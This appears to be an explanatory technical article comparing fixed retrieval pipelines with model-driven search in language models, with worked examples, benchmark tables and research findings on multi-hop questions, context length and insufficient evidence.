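# Fixed retrieval and model-driven search: when a language model should consult external sources

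## What retrieval adds to a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. In the process it picks up facts, which are spread across the numerical weights that training adjusts, and it can often reproduce them on request. What a model can answer from its weights alone is its stored knowledge, which researchers also call "parametric" knowledge (because the weights are the model's parameters) or "intrinsic" knowledge. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, such as a web page or a passage from a company manual, and giving it to the model so that the answer can draw on it. Answering this way is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

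A language model's stored knowledge ends at a certain date because its weights stop changing when training stops. The AI company Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5.2 (*Models overview*) and released it on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the model's most recent knowledge was already about five months old at release. Anthropic defines the cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", so there may also be gaps before that date.

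Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unrelated to how recent the facts are. Models learn a fact poorly when it appears in only a few documents, and they tend to fill such gaps with confident inventions, or hallucinations. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, report that this happens with novel and niche queries. Private facts are harder because they were never in the training text, and a later cutoff would not add them to a public model's weights. For example, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, describe a business system that searches a database of past exchanges between users and technicians to answer the next user with the same fault.

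External documents are also easier to inspect and update than weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which gave the technique its name, paired a model's "parametric memory" with a "non-parametric memory", an index of Wikipedia passages. People can read and check the passages behind an answer, and they can replace the index with a newer one without retraining the model.

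### How outside text reaches the model

A retriever takes a query, ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match it, and returns the top few. One family of retrievers matches words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document higher the more of the query's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. The other family uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). The network is trained so that texts that belong together get similar vectors. Word matching is good for finding an exact part number, while an embedding retriever can connect "my car won't start" with a page on ignition failure, though the two share no words.

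Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used one network to compute an embedding, or vector, for each. A second network computed a vector for the question. The retriever scored each passage by the inner product of its vector and the question's, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. It passed on the highest-scoring passages, five or ten per question during training.

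A language model can't be given every source because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is limited. The window has to hold the instructions, the question, any documents and the model's own working. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 for that model. The 2018 Wikipedia index alone contained 2.1 billion words, enough to fill well over a thousand of these windows. Adding more text also doesn't always help. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

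A language model on its own produces only text, so it cannot search anything. It needs a harness, the ordinary program around the model, which describes the available tools to the model and runs them. A tool call is a request that the model writes in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation gives the example of a user asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model writes one tool call with the query "claude shannon birth date", the search returns Shannon's Wikipedia entry among its results, and the model answers with the date, the town and a citation. Some tools do more than search. OpenAI's *Web search* guide lists separate actions for opening a page and for finding text within it.

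Many current models are also reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate working, sometimes a great deal of it, before they answer. GPT-6 Astra has five settings for reasoning effort, from low to max. A reasoning model can make a search call partway through a problem if it lacks a fact it needs. OpenAI recommends reasoning models for questions that need several sources because they can refine their searches as they read the results.

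### Who decides on a search

The most useful distinction among systems that use retrieval is who or what decides whether to search.

In fixed retrieval, the system's builder, not the model, decides when to retrieve documents, usually long before anyone asks a question. The program sends each question to the retriever and puts the results in the prompt, even if they are useless, and the model answers from what it has. *SAGE* (2026), a test set for research agents, represents this as a single step, D = Retrieve(q), where q is the question and D is the set of documents the system uses to produce one answer.

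In rule-triggered retrieval, program code monitors a signal while the model writes, such as the probability the model assigns to each word it produces, and starts a search when the signal crosses a threshold the builder has set. One example is "active retrieval", a 2023 method by Jiang and colleagues, which *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) describes as timing retrieval by predictions of the text to come. Mishra and colleagues mention cruder early systems that searched at fixed token intervals, whether or not the text at that point called for it.

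In model-driven search, the model decides when to search. In the formulation that *SAGE* uses, the model chooses at each step whether to think, call a tool, or answer. If it calls the search tool, it also writes the query, and the documents from every round accumulate as evidence for the final answer. The model can make mistakes, either by searching unnecessarily or by failing to search when it should.

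Fixed retrieval and model-driven search differ in whether the model controls the searching. The number of searches doesn't distinguish them, because a builder can write a program that always searches five times, and a model in full control may not search at all. Mishra and colleagues draw the same boundary. They treat a control policy that governs retrieval as the defining feature, and the presence of a retriever is not enough.

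Enhanced pipelines are harder to classify. Ferrazzi and colleagues describe one with a router, which determines whether a question should go to the retriever; a rewriter, which rephrases the question to look more like the documents; and a reranker, which reorders the results. They used a language model, GPT-4o, as the rewriter, but the pipeline was not model-driven, because GPT-4o had to rewrite every query and could not skip the step or request another search. The router compares each new question with two sets of sample questions, one labelled as suitable for retrieval and the other as unsuitable, and acts on the similarity. This is close to a threshold rule, but the router uses only the question, before the model starts writing, and the stages always run in the same order. Enhanced pipelines are therefore near the fixed end of the scale, though the router brings them closer to rule-triggered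 designs.

| Design | Who decides on a search | Common names in research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieval | The builder, in advance | Naive, standard, traditional, static or single-pass RAG |
| Enhanced pipeline | The builder, sometimes through a router | Enhanced or advanced RAG |
| Rule-triggered retrieval | A threshold on a measured signal | Active or adaptive retrieval |
| Model-driven search | The model | Agentic RAG, agentic search, search agents |

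Researchers do not use these names consistently, and "agent" is the least reliable of them. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) calls systems with predefined, static pipelines "workflow-based search agents", though they are fixed retrieval by the test above. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) sorts systems into static and dynamic workflows. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to classifying systems by who decides, because it reserves "agentic" for those that control when, what and how to retrieve as they reason.

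Researchers classify the well-known system Self-RAG differently. It trains a model to produce special markers in its output, some of which signal that new evidence is needed. Ferrazzi and colleagues list it as an enhanced pipeline, while Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, count it among the early forms of agentic search. The second classification seems better here because the model itself is trained to signal when to retrieve.

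Commercial services offer both fixed retrieval and model-driven search. The search models in an older OpenAI programming interface always search before responding, while in the newer interface search is a tool the model can choose to use. Microsoft documents a quick mode that sends the user's query directly to the search tool, an "agentic" mode in which the model decides whether to keep searching, and a deep research mode for extended investigations. Developers keep some control even when the model decides whether to search. With Anthropic's tool, for example, they can limit the number of searches, block particular websites, or write instructions that make the model more or less likely to search.

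The field moved along this scale in about five years. Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, published the original RAG system in 2020, with one retrieval step for each input. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT showed that a model could issue search queries and navigate web pages to collect evidence before answering. Several ways of prompting a model to search as it worked appeared in 2022. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions such as searches, Self-Ask had the model pose follow-up questions and send them to a search engine, and IRCoT used each new piece of reasoning to guide what to fetch next. Toolformer, in 2023, trained a model to decide for itself when to call a tool. These early systems relied on hand-written prompts or on examples to copy. Later agents learned to search by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward, and Lin and colleagues surveyed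 them in October 2025. Products arrived at the same time. *Deep Research Agents* (June 2025) names deep research services from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Perplexity. In October 2026, the podcast network TWiT.tv published *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity*, which compared the four chatbots' research modes. These modes take minutes to read sources and write a report with citations.

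### The questions and the scores

Whether it matters who decides depends largely on the question. One document can answer a single-fact question such as "When was Claude Shannon born?" Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two collections that Lewis and colleagues used, consist mostly of questions like this.

A multi-hop question needs facts from several documents, and often one document supplies the name needed to find the next. An example is "Who was governor of the state where Claude Shannon was born, in the year of his birth?" Any list of Michigan's governors has the answer, but the question contains neither "Michigan" nor "1916", so someone has to look up Shannon first. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are the standard datasets of multi-hop questions.

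A deep research task takes many searches and much reading, even for a skilled person. OpenAI gives the example of researching the economic impact of the drug semaglutide on healthcare systems worldwide, with specific figures and citations. Other deep research tasks have a short answer that is very hard to find, and *SAGE* includes both kinds. Anthropic puts a single-fact query at one to three searches and comparative research at ten or more. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that deep research agents often run over 20 rounds of retrieval on tasks that would take people hours.

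The basic score for all of these is accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly. Lewis and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, which is strict but easy to check. For longer answers, researchers often have another language model grade them.

Other scores measure the retriever alone. Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first k results. If a question has four relevant documents and three are in the top ten, recall@10 is 75%, whatever their order within those ten. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) does depend on order. Each relevant document adds credit, with less credit further down the list, and the total is divided by the total for a perfect ordering. With the usual discount, a document in first place gets full credit, one in third place gets half, and one in seventh place gets a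 third. If the only relevant document comes third, NDCG@10 is 0.5, even though recall@10 is 100%.

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. Despite its similar name, it does not measure document retrieval as recall@k does. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A high pass@8 shows that the system can reach the answer, but this is less useful to a user who sees only one attempt and can't tell whether it is right.

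A good retriever score does not guarantee a correct answer, and a poor one does not rule it out. On Natural Questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built got 11.8% of answers right when no retrieved document contained the answer. It must have pieced those answers together from clues or drawn them from its weights. Researchers separate stored knowledge from retrieved knowledge by running the same questions under different conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets no documents or tools, so its score reflects stored knowledge alone. In the oracle condition, it gets every document labelled as supporting some part of the correct answer, so it does not need to search. Any remaining errors come from reading, reasoning or faulty labels rather than from search.

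## Retrieving documents once, before the answer

In fixed retrieval, a program splits the documents into chunks before anyone asks a question, because whole manuals would soon fill the context window. Chunks can be much longer than the 100-word passages that Lewis and colleagues used. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), a test of how models reason about credit card agreements, used chunks of 900 tokens with an overlap of 160 between neighbours, so that a sentence at the edge of one chunk also appears in the next. Splitting loses information. A chunk that reads "maximum pressure 40 bar" is little use if the valve's name was in a heading in another chunk.

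The program then computes an embedding for each chunk and stores it in an index, a data structure for finding similar vectors quickly. Comparing a question with all 21 million Wikipedia chunks would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate method that examines only part of the index and may occasionally miss the best match.

When a question arrives, the program embeds it and gives the model the k chunks with the highest scores, where the builder chooses k. The model then writes its answer without further retrieval.

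### The formula

Lewis and colleagues expressed the process as a probability:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is one retrieved passage. The term p(z|x) is the weight that the retriever gives the passage. To compute it, the program takes the inner product of the question and passage vectors, raises e to that power, and scales the results so that the weights add up to 1. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model writes y after reading x and z. The sign Σ_z means adding the products of these two terms over the top k passages. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the rest of the index.

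Suppose the retriever returns two passages about Claude Shannon, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The model gives "1916" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The overall probability of "1916" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A passage contributes a lot only if the retriever ranks it highly and the model can get the answer from it, and passages outside the top k contribute nothing.

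Lewis and colleagues also trained the system with this formula. They adjusted the question network and the answering model to make correct answers more probable, and nobody had to label which passages were useful. They left the passage vectors unchanged, so they didn't have to rebuild the index during training. In a second version, the model could use a different passage for each word of the answer, but all the passages still came from one search.

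Conventional systems now skip the weighted sum and put all k passages into one prompt. The model then has to determine which passages to rely on, and this matters a great deal when some are misleading.

### What routers, rewriters and rerankers repair

A router can skip retrieval for messages such as "thanks, that worked", and it can choose which of several collections to search. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, tested the choice between collections by adding three irrelevant ones to the one with the answers. Their system got 90.1% of questions right, nearly as many as with the right collection alone. This shows that routing among four collections is feasible, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of fixed retrieval, because the system could also search repeatedly.

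Query rewriters address the mismatch between a question and the passage that answers it. The two are different kinds of text, and an embedding network normally needs many labelled pairs to learn to place them close together. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) avoided this need with HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), introduced in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. They had a language model write an imaginary passage answering the question, embedded that passage, and searched for real passages with similar vectors. The imaginary passage may contain false details, but the embedding should lose most of them and keep the general subject.

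On a 2019 web search test, HyDE raised the NDCG@10 of an embedding retriever trained without labelled pairs from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100. BM25 scored 50.6. HyDE helped less with a retriever trained on labelled pairs, raising its score from 62.1 to 67.4. When a weaker language model wrote the passages, HyDE lowered that retriever's score from 62.1 to 60.2.

A reranker improves the order of the retriever's results. The retriever computes its passage vectors before it has the question, so it can't compare a passage with the question in detail. A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, reads the question and one passage together and scores the pair. This is too slow for millions of passages, so the program applies it only to a shortlist. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses the top 20 passages in its experiments. A reranker can move a useful passage from fourteenth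 place to first, but it can't add one that the retriever missed.

Reranking also has a side effect. Amiraz and colleagues gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. They measured how distracting the passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. The irrelevant passages that a reranker left near the top were more distracting, on average, than those that the retriever alone had put there. Apparently what fools a reranker often fools the model too. (The measured gains from these added stages come later, with the comparisons on everyday and multi-step questions.)

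### Why one query fails on a chain of facts

An employee searching a company archive might ask, "Who manages the supplier of the recalled valve?" The archive holds a recall notice that reads "Valve V-210 recalled. Supplier: Tarnbrook Fittings." and a contact page that reads "Tarnbrook Fittings. Director: Elsa Moreau. Telephone: 555-0142."

The notice shares the words "valve", "recalled" and "supplier" with the question, so any decent retriever will find it. The contact page shares no words with the question, so BM25 scores it zero. An embedding retriever might connect "manages" with "director", but it would make the same connection for every other supplier's contact page. If there are 400 supplier contact pages and nothing in the question favours Tarnbrook's, a list with room for ten of them will include the right one 2.5% of the time.

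The added stages don't help much. HyDE would write a passage about an invented supplier. Another kind of rewriter could split the question into "Who supplied the recalled valve?" and "Who manages that supplier?", but it would write both queries before the system had read the notice, so neither would include the supplier's name. A router could narrow the search to the contact pages, but there are 400 of them. Once the name was known, a search for "Tarnbrook Fittings director" would be trivial. Rashtchian and Juan describe the same failure with a question about the specifications of a server used in "Project X". The project documents give only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database.

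Even when the question has clues to every document, the chance of missing at least one grows quickly with the number of documents needed. Suppose an answer needs three documents and the retriever finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It finds all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. To raise that to 0.9, it would have to find each document with a probability of almost 0.97. If one of the three is like the contact page, which the retriever finds with probability 0.025, the probability of finding all three drops to 0.016.

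Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each answerable question needs two to four facts from different articles. The top ten retrieved chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the 2,255 answerable questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. Among questions that require inference from one fact to another, they contained all the needed facts for 8%.

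Assuming that facts are found independently slightly underestimates how often a search finds every fact a question needs. In a sample of 50 questions, the top ten results contained about half of the individual facts, and all the facts needed for 28% of the questions. If facts were found independently, we would expect about 25% for questions that need two facts and 12% for those that need three. Some questions are probably easier to search for than others, so their facts tend to turn up together.

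### Fetching more passages

The obvious remedy is to retrieve more documents by increasing k. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on their 50-question sample. They also gave the models every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 other articles.

| Text given to the model | Questions with all needed facts | GPT-5 accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accuracy | Gemini 3 Flash accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
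| Top 4 chunks | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| Top 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| Top 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| Top 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |
| All needed articles plus 20 others | 100% | 82% | 68% | 80% |

Fetching more chunks helped, but 200 chunks of 256 tokens come to about 51,000 tokens per question, twenty times as many as ten chunks. Those 200 chunks were also about 3% of this small archive. The same share of an archive with ten million chunks would be 300,000, far more than any model could read at once.

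In other tests, accuracy levelled off or fell with more passages. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, the top 50, 100 or 200 Wikipedia pages for each question. On Natural Questions, recall rose from 76% to 82% to 87%, but accuracy went from 55.9% to 57.2% to 56.9%. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at three passages in one specialist field and five in another.

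The best number of documents to retrieve seems to depend on the retriever. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that accuracy with BM25 kept improving up to five documents, while accuracy with ColBERT, a stronger retriever, peaked at around three. The paper's explanation is that a weak retriever often misses the answer in its first few documents, so retrieving more can help, while a strong retriever has usually found the answer by then, so extra documents mostly add noise.

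Amiraz and colleagues found that putting one highly distracting passage beside the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven models. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distracting one mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to say that the connection was a misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

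Extra passages also make the prompt longer, so researchers have tried to separate the effect of length from that of competition between passages. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied how closely the added passages competed with the correct one while keeping their number and length fixed. The small model Phi-2 got 52.5% of answers exactly right from the correct passage alone, and 24.5% with 19 closely competing passages added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant ones raised accuracy to 30.5%. Competition therefore accounts for part of the loss, but most of the loss remained after the replacement.

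A longer input can lower a model's accuracy even when nothing in it competes with the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded questions with irrelevant text and checked whether models could still repeat the evidence word for word. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. With blank spaces as padding, the results varied widely by model. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and a Gemini model gained 6. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may perform better on long inputs.

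### Loading the whole collection

If the archive fits in the context window, the builder can omit the retriever and give the model the whole archive. This would solve the valve problem, because the model could read the supplier's name in the recall notice and then look for it in the contact pages.

Providing the full text also avoids the damage done by splitting documents. Banerjee and colleagues asked models questions about a research paper that was mixed with ten others and identified only by an author's name or a few words of its title. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1 when it read all eleven papers and 0.57 at best when it got three retrieved paragraphs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and 0.54. Only 38 questions had answers, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but all five models tested scored higher with full text. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* also found a slight advantage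 for full text, mainly because the retrieved chunks left out conditions and exceptions found elsewhere in the agreement.

Size is the main obstacle. The 609 articles in MultiHop-RAG total 1.2 million tokens, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can take in, and most companies have far more text than that. *CorpusQA* (2026) includes collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens, which must be reduced by retrieval or some other method.

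Finding a document within a very long prompt is also a search problem. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi and Min (2026) studied models choosing the right document from a million tokens of text. Parts of the network often located the document even when the model failed to name it, though this internal signal weakened as the collection grew. After changes to how the model distributes its attention, it performed about as well as an embedding retriever built from the same model, but it had to process a million tokens to match a search that needs much less computation. Loading every document into the prompt makes most sense for a small collection, such as a few contracts or a small manual.

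### When the documents are not enough

A passage, such as the recall notice, can be relevant and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction precise by defining a question and its documents as having sufficient context if some plausible answer follows from the information in the documents. For a multi-hop question, the documents must also contain the connecting facts. The answer need not be true, so a document with a wrong date can be sufficient for a question about that date. A program can therefore check sufficiency without having the correct answer.

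*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevance and sufficiency with a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the context was sufficient to answer each question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. It judged the context sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, whose sources people picked by hand. The figure was only 44.6% for MuSiQue, using the 20 snippets supplied with each question, and about 44% for HotpotQA, using the top five retrieved passages. Given the judge's error rate, some of these labels must be wrong, but too few to change the conclusion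 that a model often has to answer multi-hop questions from incomplete evidence.

On the 115 human-labelled cases, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult, the models behaved very differently with and without sufficient context:

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
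| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Incomplete documents can be worse than none, because they seem to make a model more likely to answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro only pages without the answer, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, even though they had instructed it to report that the answer was missing. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help.

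A model that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the standard datasets, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of such questions, by combining partial evidence with stored knowledge or by guessing between two options. The researchers therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain, which raised accuracy on the questions answered by up to 10%.

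Newer models may be more cautious. In the research-paper test by Banerjee and colleagues, models from 2025 and 2026 declined 24–40% of answerable questions when given only retrieved paragraphs, compared with 13–18% when given the full papers. Many of these refusals were reasonable, since the retriever had missed the relevant paragraph. But the employee asking about the valve would still have no answer, and a fixed pipeline cannot search again.

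### Cost, delay and auditing

Questions that one passage can answer rarely need a second search, and fixed retrieval makes token use and delay easier to predict. Ten chunks of 256 tokens add about 2,560 tokens to each prompt, however hard the question is. The user waits for one search and one answer. A rewriter or reranker adds to the delay, but by about the same amount each time.

Fixed retrieval is also easy to audit. If the index and settings stay the same, the same question normally returns the same passages, so an engineer investigating a wrong answer can rerun the search and check whether it returned the document containing the evidence. If it didn't, the fault lies in the search or the collection. Otherwise, the fault lies in how the model read the document. Engineers can also test the retriever on its own. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often retrieval found all the needed facts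 for 2,255 questions before they ran any language model.

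## Searching in the course of reasoning

In model-driven search, the harness runs a simple loop and keeps a history of everything that has happened so far:

```
history = [instructions, question]
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    output = model(history)
    if output is an answer:
        return output
    result = run_tool(output)     # search, open or find
    add output and result to history
return "no answer"
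```

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, write the same loop as two formulas:

C_t = [I, x, y_0, O_0, …, y_{t−1}, O_{t−1}]

y_t ~ π_θ(· | C_t)

C_t is the context at turn t. It contains the instructions and tool descriptions I, the question x, and each earlier model output y followed by its result O. In the second formula, the model π_θ generates its next output from that context. The model carries nothing else from one turn to the next, so it can use an earlier finding only while that finding is still in the context.

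A limit on turns or time stops a model that would otherwise search forever. Builders now set this limit high. For example, Liu and Zhu (2026) allowed 128 turns and 150 minutes per question in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*.

The question about the recalled valve, which defeated a single search, takes three turns:

| Turn | What the model does | What the harness adds to the history |
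|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "recalled valve supplier" | "Valve V-210 recalled. Supplier: Tarnbrook Fittings." |
| 2 | Searches for "Tarnbrook Fittings director" | "Tarnbrook Fittings. Director: Elsa Moreau. Telephone: 555-0142." |
| 3 | Answers "Elsa Moreau" | Nothing, because the run is over |

The second query contains a name that the model did not have when it wrote the first. Only two documents in the archive contain the words "Tarnbrook Fittings", and the model has already read one of them.

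In the loop, the model can adjust the number of searches to the question as results come in. A program that always searches twice, with a model extracting a name in between, could get the same answer here. But it would run an unnecessary search for "What is the valve's maximum pressure?", and it would stop one search too early if another company had since bought the supplier.

### How the loop developed

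Self-Ask (2022) sent its follow-up questions to Google's search service. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) notes that Self-Ask still needed a model that could answer each follow-up question on its own.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B with six worked examples of answering HotpotQA questions by alternating thoughts and actions. The model could search for a Wikipedia page by name, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. Most current search agents still use this loop of thought and action.

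ReAct's first results were mixed. It got 27.4% of HotpotQA answers exactly right, while the same model got 29.4% by reasoning without search. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9% and reasoning without search scored 56.3%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the HotpotQA failures. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. However, 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action.

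IRCoT, a method from Khot and colleagues, searches on a fixed schedule. The program first retrieves paragraphs using the question as the query. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which the program uses as the next query. This repeats until the model writes "answer is" or has taken eight steps. In one example, the question is in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The ride's Wikipedia page doesn't name the country, but once the model has written that Mack Rides made it, the program can search for the company.

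IRCoT uses the model's sentences as search queries, but it is only partly model-driven because the model can't skip a search. With GPT-3, the share of needed paragraphs it found on four multi-hop datasets was 11 to 23 percentage points higher than with a single search. Answers improved on three of the datasets, by 7 to 13 points on a scale that gives partial credit for matching words. They did not improve on the fourth, probably because GPT-3 could already produce many of the facts without searching.

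In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a reasoning model search while it was reasoning. When the model was unsure of something, it could write a query between two special markers. The program then paused the model, ran the query and inserted a condensed version of the results, and the model continued. The same model wrote this version in a separate call, where it read the web pages along with the query and its reasoning so far, and condensed them to what it needed. Inserting whole pages would have interrupted the reasoning with a lot of irrelevant text.

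### Search-o1 compared with a single search

Li and colleagues tested the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview with four ways of getting information. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and those in the first two columns are averages over datasets. GPQA is a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Method | Single-fact questions (2 datasets) | Multi-hop questions (4 datasets) | GPQA | Coding problems |
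|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 38.4 | 26.8 | 58.1 | 33.0 |
| One search, ten documents | 47.6 | 33.9 | 58.6 | 24.1 |
| Model-driven search | 47.8 | 41.8 | 61.6 | 26.8 |
| Search-o1 (adds condensing) | 48.7 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 33.0 |

Search-o1 beat a single search by about ten points on multi-hop questions, which Li and colleagues report as a relative gain of 29.6%. On single-fact questions, letting the model control the search made almost no difference, as one would expect when a single document has the answer.

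More than half of the multi-hop gain came from one dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, where the score rose from 35.6% to 58.0%, while Search-o1 gained less than a point on Bamboogle. The five-point lead on GPQA amounts to ten questions out of 198. On coding problems, retrieval lowered the model's score, and condensing the documents only restored it to its level without search.

Long reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary for following a chain of simple facts. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, also gained about nine points on the multi-hop datasets when it controlled its own searches, but it gained nothing on GPQA. All these models date from 2024, so the exact gaps may be different today.

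### Planning and wording the searches

Many harder questions don't name their subject. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 such questions, each giving a set of obscure clues, and a single fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages to search. The model has to decide which clue to pursue first.

Liu and Zhu ran six models on this test and found that two of the best planned differently. GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate early and check it against the remaining clues, while Kimi K2.6 tended to try many candidates. GLM was right on 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi was right on 68 that GLM got wrong. In one case, GLM identified an article's author in 19 turns and worked from there to the answer, while Kimi spent 90 turns guessing at the answer directly and never found the author.

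The wording of queries matters a great deal. All six models used the same retriever, but the weakest, gpt-oss-120b, retrieved 52.0% of the documents that suffice to derive the answer, while the strongest, GLM 5.1, retrieved 78.7%. The amount of searching doesn't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-120b made a median of 33 searches per question and GLM 5.1 made only 14.

After a failed search, a model can add a detail, drop one, try a different angle, or send nearly the same query again, which is usually pointless. gpt-oss-120b repeated itself this way on 5.0% of its moves, and the other models did so on 1.5% or fewer. Liu and Zhu found no sign that changing angle often was a weakness. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but within the same question, repeated queries were also associated with a lower chance of finding a document that contained the answer.

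Logs from other systems also show models running out of new searches to try. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that agents add or remove search terms only in the early rounds and begin to repeat themselves from about the third. In *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests, agents increasingly retried earlier searches when looking for facts, but kept trying different approaches when the task called for reasoning. The best agents in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a test on 800 PDF documents, matched human searchers in accuracy but relied on many searches to make up for weak planning.

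Many harnesses also let the model send several queries in one turn, which saves time and lets it try different angles before committing to one. GLM 5.1 sent 1.87 queries per turn on average. In Liu and Zhu's data, sending more queries per turn correlated with slightly higher accuracy, even among models answering the same question, though Kimi K2.6 did well with about one per turn.

Parallel queries can't use each other's results, so they wouldn't help with the second hop of the valve question. They can also duplicate each other. *QREF* (2026) examined 1,992 batches of queries from the search agent WebSailor and found at least one fault in 47% of them. Batches with vague queries were more likely to contain several near-copies of the same search.

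### Reading documents and checking the evidence

Search results usually show only a short extract from each document, so a model may need to read further, as one run that Vuong and colleagues describe shows. The model had to find which room the author of a bestseller had credited, in the book's introduction, with getting them to start writing. The only clues were biographical, such as that the author was the oldest of three children and had worked as a reporter.

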